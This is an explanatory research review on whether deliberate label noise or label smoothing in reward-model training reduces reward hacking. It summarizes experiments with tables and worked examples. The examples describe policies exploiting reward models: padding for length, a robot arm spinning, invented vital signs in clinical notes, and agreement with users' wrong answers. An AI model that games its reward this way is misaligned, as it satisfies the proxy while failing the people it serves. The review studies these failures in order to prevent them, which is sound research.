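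This is fairly good evidence that flips make best-of-n exploitation worse, but the researchers published curves without summary figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They tested only one flip rate and one small proxy size, and they meant the flips to imitate disagreement among annotators, not to regularize the model. Each proxy also made five passes over the same flipped labels, so it could have memorized them. A single pass might have done less harm, and so might a lower flip rate, since flipping 5% of labels destroys far less information than flipping 25%.

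### Does noise change how gold reward grows with data?

In Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They prove that the law holds for noisy labels as well as clean ones.

The proof for noisy labels relies on averaging. It uses a procedure that selects about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and ranks each response by its share of wins. Any one label may be wrong, but as the number of comparisons grows, the share of wins becomes reliable and the expected loss from choosing the top-ranked response approaches zero.

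When the noise scale equals the spread of gold rewards, the proof's bound on that loss falls below one standard deviation of gold reward only at around 10⁷⁰ comparisons. The theorem establishes that noise doesn't change the shape of the law in the long run, but it gives almost no information about how much harm noise does in a real dataset.

Aouad and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They compared proxies trained on their 70-billion-parameter gold model's noise-free labels with proxies trained on labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of which were different. They kept the initial weights, the order of the comparisons and the test responses the same, so that only the labels differed. They optimized against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n, and "tilting", which reweights sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.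 The table shows how well √(log M) explained the peak gold reward, as R²:

| Proxy | Method | Noise-free labels | Sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The law still held with noise, but it fitted less closely. For the smaller proxy with sampled labels, plain log M fitted very slightly better. The researchers did not test noise on their largest proxy, which had 4 billion parameters.

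Even with a high R², the noise could have lowered every peak a good deal. R² measures how closely the peaks follow a curve of a given shape, and the researchers fitted that curve's height and slope separately for each kind of label. They don't report how much the noise lowered the gold reward.

Their formula for the maximum gain, σ_R √(2 log(1 + 2pM)), allows a rough estimate of the effect of uniform flips. If flipping 25% of labels makes M comparisons only as informative as M/4, as it does near a tie, and 1% of all responses suit a given prompt (p = 0.01), the maximum gain falls by 10% with 80,000 comparisons, 14% with 10,000 and 23% with 1,000. Further optimization also stops helping about 1.4 nats of KL earlier, so a developer using best-of-n should stop at roughly a quarter as many samples. If this estimate is roughly right, flips reduce the maximum gain slightly with a very large dataset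 and substantially with a small one.

### Sampled labels are not uniform flips

Drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of them, but this was probably milder than flipping 25% uniformly. The sampled labels mostly contradict the gold ranking on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. They favor the worse response 38% of the time when the gap in gold score is 0.5, and 1.8% of the time when it is 4. Uniform flips reverse labels equally often whatever the gap.

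Sampled labels also match what the Bradley–Terry loss assumes, so they don't shrink and cap the learned gaps as uniform flips do. That the scaling law holds with sampled labels therefore isn't evidence that a developer can safely flip a third of the labels.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the same contrast with two requests. In the first, the user wants to move an appointment to 10 AM, and one of the two responses moves it to 2 PM. Annotators will nearly always agree on which response is better. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable annotators may disagree. Natural noise mostly affects the second kind of comparison. Deliberate flips would also sometimes train the reward model to prefer the 2 PM response.

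### Do methods that remove noise undo the damage?

Several methods from 2026 are designed to protect reward models from wrong labels. Their design assumes that noise is harmful, so the experiments don't test whether it could help, but they do show how much damage flipped labels cause and how much of it is recoverable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* builds each reward from a small number of non-negative factors, in the hope that few of them will capture accidental patterns such as length. The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, with the fullest results at 25%. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for ordinary Bradley–Terry models and for the new method:

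| Base model and training pairs | Ordinary, no added flips | Ordinary, 25% flips | New method, no added flips | New method, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.3% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Results from the ordinary models support the argument about limited data. Flips lowered their accuracy by 3.4 and 8.2 percentage points with 40,000 pairs, but only by 0.9 and 1.1 points with 400,000. For both base models, 400,000 pairs with flips gave higher accuracy than 40,000 without, as expected if flipping 25% of labels makes each label worth roughly a quarter or an eighth of a clean one.

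The new method was more accurate in every row, but not always more resistant to noise. On the older Gemma model, flipping labels reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary method's at both dataset sizes. It also used five times the learning rate, so the factors may not explain its whole advantage.

None of these noise tests involved a policy. The researchers also ran best-of-n with up to 405 responses and trained policies with PPO, but they describe no added flips in either experiment. In the best-of-n experiment, the ordinary reward model showed hacking, while the new one stayed closer to the gold score. The method's accuracy therefore tolerated added noise, but these results don't show whether it still resists hacking when labels are deliberately flipped.

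*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* comes closer to testing both together. Its method, SelectiveRM, assumes that similar responses should have similar labels. It matches the model's predictions to the labels of similar examples and drops the data where the two disagree most. The share it drops is set to the estimated noise rate. The model trains on labels that rate single responses as good or bad, not on pairwise comparisons.

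With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.083 on HelpSteer's clean test labels and 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF's. SelectiveRM lowered these errors to 0.063 and 0.057. Its error on HelpSteer still rose steadily, from 0.056 with 5% of the labels flipped to 0.063 with 20%, and the share of variance it explained fell from 38% to 31%.

The researchers then used GRPO to train two 7-billion-parameter policies with each reward model and measured how often the policies responded safely to attempts to elicit harmful content. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses:

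| Policy and benchmark | Ordinary reward model | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5, FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5, DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2, HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| Llama 2, FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2, DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

The policies trained with SelectiveRM were safer on all six tests, though mostly by small amounts. The researchers attribute the lower scores of the ordinary reward model to hacking caused by noisy labels. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a reward model trained on clean labels. They also stopped training after 20 steps, partly to avoid overoptimization, so the scores compare the policies at one early point and don't show how either would have done with more optimization.

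Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate a separate error rate for every example, in each direction, and then correct the training loss in the same way as robust DPO. They report more accurate reward models than earlier noise-removal methods and better policies after RLHF.

The correction makes the labels more variable. Suppose labels are 1 for good and 0 for bad, and a quarter of each kind are wrong. Pan and colleagues' formula replaces an observed 1 with 1.5 and an observed 0 with −0.5. These values average out to the true labels, but they are twice as far apart as the originals, so their variance is four times as large. The correction removes the bias that flips introduce but doesn't recover the lost information. A developer who flipped the labels deliberately would do better to train on the originals.

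## Does label noise curb overconfidence on unfamiliar responses?

Label noise does little to curb overconfidence on unfamiliar responses. Flipping or smoothing labels limits the reward gaps a model learns on its training pairs and often improves its calibration on similar pairs. But as a policy is optimized, it soon produces responses unlike any in the training data, and their scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates.

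### A cap on training pairs does not cap the score

Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, with r = wx, where x is the length in hundreds of words. Every training pair compares a response of 100 words with one of 200, or one of 200 with one of 300. In this range, each extra hundred words makes a response 2 points better, because short answers leave things out. Beyond 300 words, extra length is padding and makes the response worse.

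Every training pair has a true gap of 2, so clean labels give w = 2. Flipping 10% of the labels, or smoothing at 0.1, reduces the learned gap, and therefore w, to 1.42. The model then gives the longer response in each training pair an 80% chance of winning instead of 88%.

If the policy now writes 2,000 words, its response is 17 units longer than a 300-word one, and the model scores it 17 × 1.42 = 24 points higher. That is eleven times the cap of 2.20 for training pairs at this flip rate. The model's predicted probability that the padded response is worse is one in 28 billion. With clean labels the gap would have been 34 points, so the noise made the scoring error smaller but left the predicted probability practically unchanged.

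Smoothing helps more if the longer response always won in training. Clean labels would then push w up without limit, while smoothing would stop it at 2.20. But the score would still rise by 2.20 for every extra hundred words, because the loss depends only on the score gaps in observed pairs and contains no information about where that slope should change.

Real reward models are more complicated, but the last step of the usual design is also linear. The network turns a response into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The numbers are bounded, so the score is too, but the bounds need not match the range that the labels cover. A single model's score also doesn't show whether the model is extrapolating, although disagreement among several models can.

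Flipping labels can make extrapolation worse by weakening the features that matter relative to accidental ones. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by one unit of quality, worth 1 point, and one of them, chosen independently of quality, has an extra exclamation mark, worth nothing. With 400 pairs, chance typically gives the exclamation mark a weight of about 0.1, positive or negative. Flipping 25% of the labels leaves that weight about the same but reduces the weight on quality from 1 to 0.47.

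This barely affects accuracy on similar pairs, because one exclamation mark never outweighs one unit of quality. But a policy might be able to add either 3 units of quality or 30 exclamation marks. If the accidental weight on exclamation marks is positive, a reward model trained with clean labels adds about 3 points for either change. One trained with flipped labels adds 1.4 points for the quality and still about 3 for the exclamation marks.

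### Noisy preferences in simulated robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in simulated control tasks. They trained small reward networks with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of recorded attempts, then trained policies on the learned rewards for a million steps of reinforcement learning. Each task has a known true reward, so they could measure how well the policies actually did.

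The learned rewards often failed even with error-free labels. These results come from 52,326 preference pairs and average three random seeds:

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

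The failures resemble the length example. In the Reacher data, fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. An arm trained on this reward folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward gave this policy 45.0 points, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. In the Feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

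Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of label noise, including random flips at a 10% rate. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies' true performance fell sharply. Their most detailed measurements use milder noise, in which labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities and 2.7% to 2.9% of the labels are wrong.

To compare each learned reward with the true one, they used a distance called EPIC. It ignores differences that can't change the best policy, such as the scale of the rewards, so the shrinkage that noise causes can't explain the results. For the Feeding task, the distances from the true reward were:

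| Training labels | On the training distribution | On the distribution that reinforcement learning reached |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Clean | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on familiar data but further from it on the responses the policy produced. A developer who checked only the training distribution would have wrongly chosen the model trained on noisy labels.

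The differences are only about 0.03, from three seeds and without error bars. The distances also depend heavily on which policies supply the states. In another of the paper's comparisons, apparently the same clean-label reward was 0.309 from the true reward. Network size can also cause such a reversal. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training distribution (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the distribution reached by reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

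Tien and colleagues also estimated how far each policy moved from the reward model's training data, using the KL divergence in both directions added together:

| Setting | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, 7,140 pairs | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 pairs | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Distractors are inputs that the true reward ignores, such as the angles of the robot's joints. Noise nearly tripled the shift when distractors were present but increased it only slightly when they were absent. Performance also dropped most when noise and distractors occurred together, as we would expect from the exclamation-mark example. A reward model for a language model has many potential distractors, including length, formatting and stock phrases.

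The larger Reacher dataset is an exception, since noise slightly reduced the shift there. But adding preference data seemed to make policies trained on noisy labels perform worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that more data averages out the noise. The reward networks were tiny and had no pretraining, so the sizes of these effects probably don't transfer to language models.

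### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is a weak test

There is some evidence that label smoothing helps reward models generalize. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* includes a comparison of ordinary and smoothed models trained on about 40,000 pairs and tested on three benchmarks from other sources:

| Test set | Gemma 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2B, smoothed | Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | Gemma 2 2B, smoothed |
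|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-Alignment | 61.5% | 66.7% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| MT-Bench | 65.8% | 63.6% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| RewardBench | 61.1% | 65.8% | 67.5% | 74.7% |

Smoothing improved accuracy in three of the six comparisons. The RewardBench gains came from the safety and reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. Much of these gains may be due to chance, because in the same paper's flipping experiments, the ordinary models trained on 40,000 unflipped pairs did about as well on RewardBench as the smoothed models.

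Benchmark accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but optimization selects the highest-scoring responses. In image classifiers, smoothing can improve overall accuracy while making the most confident predictions less reliable.

### Evidence from image classifiers: smoothing changes which errors look confident

In selective classification, a system answers only when its classifier is confident and passes doubtful cases to a person. Only the ranking of the confidences matters. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing damaged this ranking on large image tasks, and that more smoothing damaged it more.

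Their explanation concerns the logits, the numbers that a classifier assigns to the possible classes before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose smoothing spreads a share α of the target evenly over K classes. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes the highest logit down with a strength of

α(1 − P_error) − α/K,

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push is about 0.1 for a prediction that is certainly right, 0.05 for one with an even chance, and almost zero for one that is certainly wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than mistaken ones.

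If the classifier fitted the data equally well everywhere, this wouldn't matter, because smoothed targets keep their order. The damage comes from inputs that it fits poorly. Xia and colleagues took classifiers trained on photographs, tested them on photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and kept the most confident 10% of all predictions:

| Smoothing (α) | Error on the photographs kept | Error on the sketches kept |
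|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The number of sketches among the confident predictions also doubled, from 1,148 without smoothing to 2,362 at the highest level. Smoothing lowered the error rate over all the images, so it would have looked like an improvement on accuracy alone.

The same calculation works for a reward gap. Relative to ordinary training, smoothing at rate ε pushes the gap on a pair narrower with strength ε(2p − 1), where p is the true probability that the response the model favors is better. Smoothing therefore narrows the gap when the model favors the better response and has no effect when the pair is a toss-up. When the model favors the worse response, smoothing widens the gap, because it weakens the labels that would correct the mistake.

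Best-of-n also resembles selective classification, because it keeps the response that the reward model is most confident will beat the others. But best-of-n compares responses to one prompt, while Xia and colleagues compared predictions across different images. They also trained their classifiers from scratch, whereas developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for a single pass over the data. Their experiment makes it plausible that smoothing raises the ranking of bad unfamiliar responses, but doesn't show how often this happens.

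Centering the logits and dividing them by their overall size restores much of the lost ranking when there are many classes, but this doesn't work for reward models trained on pairs. With only two outcomes, the centered logits are g/2 and −g/2 for a reward gap of g, so dividing by their size gives every pair the same confidence.

### Evidence from image classifiers: robustness that fails under stronger attacks

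An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) proposed smoothing as a defence, on the grounds that it brings the logits closer together and reduces the differences in gradient that attacks exploit.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They compared a smoothed network with two versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The standard attack takes 20 small steps along the network's gradient. The stronger ones vary the starting point, the target class or the step size. Accuracy under attack was:

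| Training method | Standard attack | MultiTargeted | Auto-PGD | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 74.8% | 25.0% | 6.9% | 0.15% |
| Standard adversarial training | 51.2% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
| TRADES adversarial training | 55.1% | 52.6% | 53.2% | 52.7% |

Label smoothing looked like the best defence because the standard attack failed to find the smoothed network's weaknesses. Images made to fool an ordinary network also reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to about 8%. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) attributes such results to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer leads an attack to the errors. The test used extreme smoothing, with a target of only 19% for the correct class.

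Gradient masking wouldn't protect a reward model, because best-of-n and PPO use its scores, not its gradient with respect to the text. But a smoothed reward model may still look robust in a weak test, such as best-of-n with a small n or a short training run in which its narrow score gaps slow the policy down, and then fail under more optimization pressure. The accuracy figures don't transfer to reward models, because these attacks are allowed to change each pixel only slightly, whereas a policy can rewrite the whole response.

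### Penalties on the scores

Some methods restrain the scores directly. The best tested is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They found that Bradley–Terry training widens reward gaps largely by stretching the hidden states, whose lengths become more and more uneven. They add this penalty to the loss:

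λ · (the mean of all rewards in the batch)²,

where λ sets its strength. Hong and colleagues explain that it pulls on each response in proportion to that response's own reward, which would restrain outliers. The formula doesn't do this. It pulls every reward in the batch by the same amount, in proportion to the batch mean. Over random batches of B pairs, the penalty averages

λ · [μ² + Var(s)/(4B)],

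where μ is the mean reward and s is the sum of the two rewards in a pair. A pair with rewards of +50 and −50 has s = 0 and adds nothing, so the penalty doesn't cap reward gaps at all. It discourages pairs in which both responses score very high or both very low, a common level that the Bradley–Terry loss ignores. That may be why the penalty helps on unfamiliar responses, but the experiments don't settle it.

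Hong and colleagues tested reward models on combinations of new prompts and responses from new language models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. On new prompts, an ordinary model's rank agreement with the gold scores fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from new language models. The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best agreement in every setting. A hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a fixed limit, beat ordinary training only occasionally. Of the methods they compared, the hinge loss is the closest to the cap that smoothing provides, so this result suggests that capping gaps on training pairs isn't enough.

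They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model. Gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the ordinary model and kept rising with the penalized one. They plotted gold reward against training time rather than KL divergence, so part of the difference could reflect how far each policy had moved from its starting point.

With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty traded one kind of accuracy for another on RM-Bench:

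| Penalty strength (λ) | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues chose the middle setting to train a policy. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 39% shorter. The gain in win rate is small, but the shorter answers suggest that the policy exploited length less.

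Other results are mixed. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards but left it out of the final recipe. In *When Distance Distracts* (2025), normalizing the hidden state before the final layer helped slightly in some categories but did worse on fine-grained comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues found that their regularizer kept rewards bounded on held-out responses, while unregularized rewards became extreme.

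A developer can also discourage the policy from producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does this by penalizing actions that the data don't support. Gold reward kept rising with proxy reward models of three sizes, while most of the alternative methods overoptimized. But when Tien and colleagues used a second network to detect and penalize their robots' departures from the training data, performance got worse because the policies exploited that network too.

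### Labels where the policy is going

Unlike a penalty, new labels can give the reward model information about which unfamiliar responses are bad. In the length example, one comparison in which people prefer a 300-word response to a 2,000-word one would pull on w about as hard as 21 ordinary labels that favor the shorter response.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, asked which responses experts should label if they can label only a few. The labels correct an automated judge before a policy optimizes against it. Developers often label typical outputs from the starting policy, which seldom include the rare outputs that the judge overrates.

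They prove that optimizing the corrected score r instead of the true reward h costs at most

C · Var(h − r) / (2β_KL),

measured by true reward less the KL penalty. The variance is over the responses chosen for labeling. C is the coverage factor, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policies that optimization might produce and its chance of selection for labeling. If a policy will often write a response that experts almost never see, C is enormous.

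Envelope sampling keeps C as low as possible in the worst case, assuming the true reward and the corrected score are both close to the judge's score. In practice, a developer trains a policy against the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps its less likely outputs more often. Repeated rounds of RLHF also add labels for newer policies' outputs, but each round requires another training run.

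In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues used just eight labeled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the policy:

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
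| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling mostly prevented harm and barely raised quality above its starting level. An AI model, rather than physicians, supplied the reference labels and quality scores.

The other experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% if the labels were on typical answers, but 2.1% if they were on envelope samples. Typical answers were nearly always correct, so covering every right and wrong answer took more than 14,000 draws, compared with 450 for envelope sampling. The test was idealized, since each question had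 only two possible answers and each label replaced the judge's score exactly.

Both experiments corrected judges that score single responses, not reward models trained on preference pairs, but coverage matters for the same reason in both kinds of model. Deliberate label noise would be especially harmful here because so much depends on a few labels. If a developer randomly reversed 10% of such labels, a set of eight would have a 57% chance of containing at least one error.

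## Does label smoothing protect a policy trained against the reward model?

No published experiment clearly shows that smoothing every label by the same amount makes a reward model harder to exploit. Policies did improve in several studies that softened labels, but most of those studies removed noise by treating some pairs differently from others, either reversing labels that looked wrong or discounting responses with little evidence behind them.

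### Finding the suspect labels first

Wang and colleagues looked for labelling mistakes in HH-RLHF using ten reward models trained on the same pairs in different orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label.

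GPT-4's judgments suggest that the measure identifies real labeling errors. In groups of 500 validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels where the strength was highest, 54.4% where it was near zero and 16.4% where it was lowest. In one pair with a strength of −5.86, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

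Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth separately:

| Pairs, from weakest to strongest | Validation accuracy | Effect of changing the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Below chance | Reversing them gave accuracy close to that of normal pairs |
| 20–40% | About chance | Smoothing did almost nothing (tested on the upper half of this band) |
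| 40–90% | Well above chance | Not tested separately |
| Strongest 10% | Above chance, but not the best | Smoothing reduced overfitting early on, though accuracy fell later |

Most of the weakest labels were wrong to begin with, so reversing them reduces label noise, whereas random flipping adds it. Wang and colleagues say that flipping and smoothing help with noisy preferences "provided that you can accurately identify noisy preference data".

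*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same team, gives smoothing constants of 0.05 and 0.2 for the weakest tenth of pairs and 0.8 for the strongest. Its formulas use the constant in two opposite ways. The results for the strongest pairs make sense only if the constant is the target probability for the labelled winner, since otherwise 0.8 would teach the model to prefer the worse response. If the same reading applies to the weakest tenth, "smoothing" there trains the model to give the labelled winner a 5% or 20% chance, which is close to fully reversing the label.

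The second paper also sets the targets automatically, by passing each pair's preference strength through the logistic function. This gives "That's a tough one" a target of 0.3%. A pair with a strength of 0.0027, in which both responses ask the user what kind of exercise program they want, gets a target of 50.1%, practically a tie. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address, with a strength of 9.16, gets 99.99%. Uniform smoothing at 0.1 would set all three targets to 90%. The strength-based labels are soft only where the ten models' preference strength is close to zero, and otherwise about as hard as the originals.

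The ten models learned from the same labels they are used to check, so they share any bias in the data, such as the preference for longer responses that Verhoeven and colleagues found. If an annotator rightly preferred a short answer, the models might give that pair a negative strength, and the "correction" would increase the length bias. Agreement with GPT-4 is some reassurance, although GPT-4 could have the same bias.

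### PPO without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues used PPO to train policies against several of these reward models, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They removed the KL penalty so that differences between the reward models would show. KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, and also with one that added only the adaptive margin, which trains towards wider score gaps on pairs with stronger preferences. With the three reward models that corrected or softened suspect labels, KL rose at a steady rate and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) fluctuated less.

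This kind of stability is useful, but it isn't the same as resistance to exploitation, because a policy can drift steadily towards bad responses. The researchers did not plot gold reward, and without a KL penalty the policies ended up at different distances from their starting point.

The second paper compares the finished policies with one trained on the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged 100 responses in each category, and the table gives wins and losses, leaving out ties:

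| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin only | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Suspect labels reversed | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Both | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Strength-based soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Reversing suspect labels produced nearly all of the improvement in harmlessness, and soft labels won only three more comparisons. On Reddit summaries, where about 15% of the training pairs had negative strength, the margin alone did as well as soft labels. The differences in helpfulness are small enough to be due to chance. Soft labels may have helped on news summaries, but reversing labels and adding a margin explain most of the results in the table.

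Wang and colleagues took every reward model at the end of its first pass through the training data, so overfitting during later passes can't explain these results. On HH-RLHF, the ordinary model's accuracy peaked near that point.

Results were similar on two general benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the policy scored 5.82 with the ordinary reward model, 6.22 with reversed labels and 6.32 with soft labels. On Arena-Hard, it scored 50 with the ordinary model, 55.2 with reversed labels and 55.3 with soft labels. The soft-label policy's answers were also 14% longer, which could have raised its scores if the judge favors longer answers. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained with the same smoothing on every pair, so it can't show what uniform smoothing would have done.

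### Why a rarely compared response can get the top score

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) attributes overoptimization to having much more comparison data on some options than on others. The paper uses a multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem with a few options, called arms, that each have one score. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but with arm 3 only once.

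Arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 73%, so arm 3 wins its only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, ordinary maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry training gives arm 3 an infinitely high score, because it has never lost. A policy that optimizes hard enough will then always choose arm 3, and the policy's true reward falls to 0.

Zhu and colleagues prove that more data may not help. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-arm problem in which this failure occurs at least 9% of the time. With many rare arms, the chance approaches certainty, because a lucky result on any one of them is enough. A language model can write many responses whose features are rare in the training data, so the example seems to represent one route to exploitation fairly well.

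Uniform smoothing doesn't stop best-of-n from choosing arm 3. At ε = 0.1, it reduces arm 3's lead over arm 1 from infinity to 2.20 points, but arm 3 still has the top score.

Stopping training early does help. If all the scores start equal, one step of gradient descent over the whole dataset gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Arm 1 might have 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of 461, while arm 3 has a difference of 1. Zhu and colleagues offer this as a reason reward models do well after only one or two passes over the data.

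### Moving each label towards the model's own prediction

Their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, trains for longer but changes the labels along the way. After each pass over the data, it replaces every label with a weighted average:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · σ(g),

where g is the model's current reward gap on the pair and s sets how far the label moves. With language models they used s = 0.7. The table follows three pairs through two rounds, with invented predictions. Every label starts at 1 for the response that the annotator chose:

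| Pair | Prediction after round 1 | New label | Prediction after round 2 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar pairs agree with the label | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Few similar pairs exist | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Many similar pairs contradict the label | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

For the first pair, the new label after round 1 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.86. The second label moves towards a tie, and the third favours the other response by the end of round 2. The method therefore reverses suspect labels much as Wang and colleagues did, but with one model instead of ten. It has the same weakness, because a model that is confidently wrong will rewrite the labels that could have corrected it.

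In the bandit, it is possible to work out where this process ends. Each update that pushes a score up comes from a difference between labels and predictions, and the labels then move to close that difference. If all scores start at zero and the steps are small, the two movements stay in proportion, and the process stops when every arm i satisfies

(sN/η) · rᵢ = actual wins − predicted wins,

where N is the total number of comparisons and η is the learning rate. This is exactly the condition for maximum likelihood with a penalty on the squares of the scores. An arm with a single comparison can't win more than one more time than predicted, so its score can't exceed η/(sN), however the comparison turned out.

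Suppose that in 60 comparisons, arm 1 wins 43 of its 59 against arm 2, and arm 3 wins its only comparison. If s is a tenth of η, as in Zhu and colleagues' bandit experiment, the final scores are 0.34 for arm 1, −0.43 for arm 2 and 0.09 for arm 3, so the best arm ranks first again. The gap between arms 1 and 2 is 0.78, somewhat below its true value of 1.

Zhu and colleagues are more pessimistic in their own analysis, concluding that every gap eventually shrinks to zero, so the method works only if training stops in time or the step sizes are well chosen. But their equation doesn't match their algorithm. When the first arm loses a comparison, the equation moves the winner's label towards the loser's predicted chance of winning, whereas the algorithm moves it towards the winner's own predicted chance, so the gaps don't collapse.

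So in this simple setting, the protection comes from a penalty on large scores, which a developer could add without changing the labels. The equivalence also holds when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with the penalty applied to the squared weights. It may not hold for a network that learns its own features, or for a value of s as large as 0.7.

### Results with language models

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a gold-and-proxy experiment. A 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF supplied the gold reward, and they drew noisy labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. The proxy reward models had 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 125 million.

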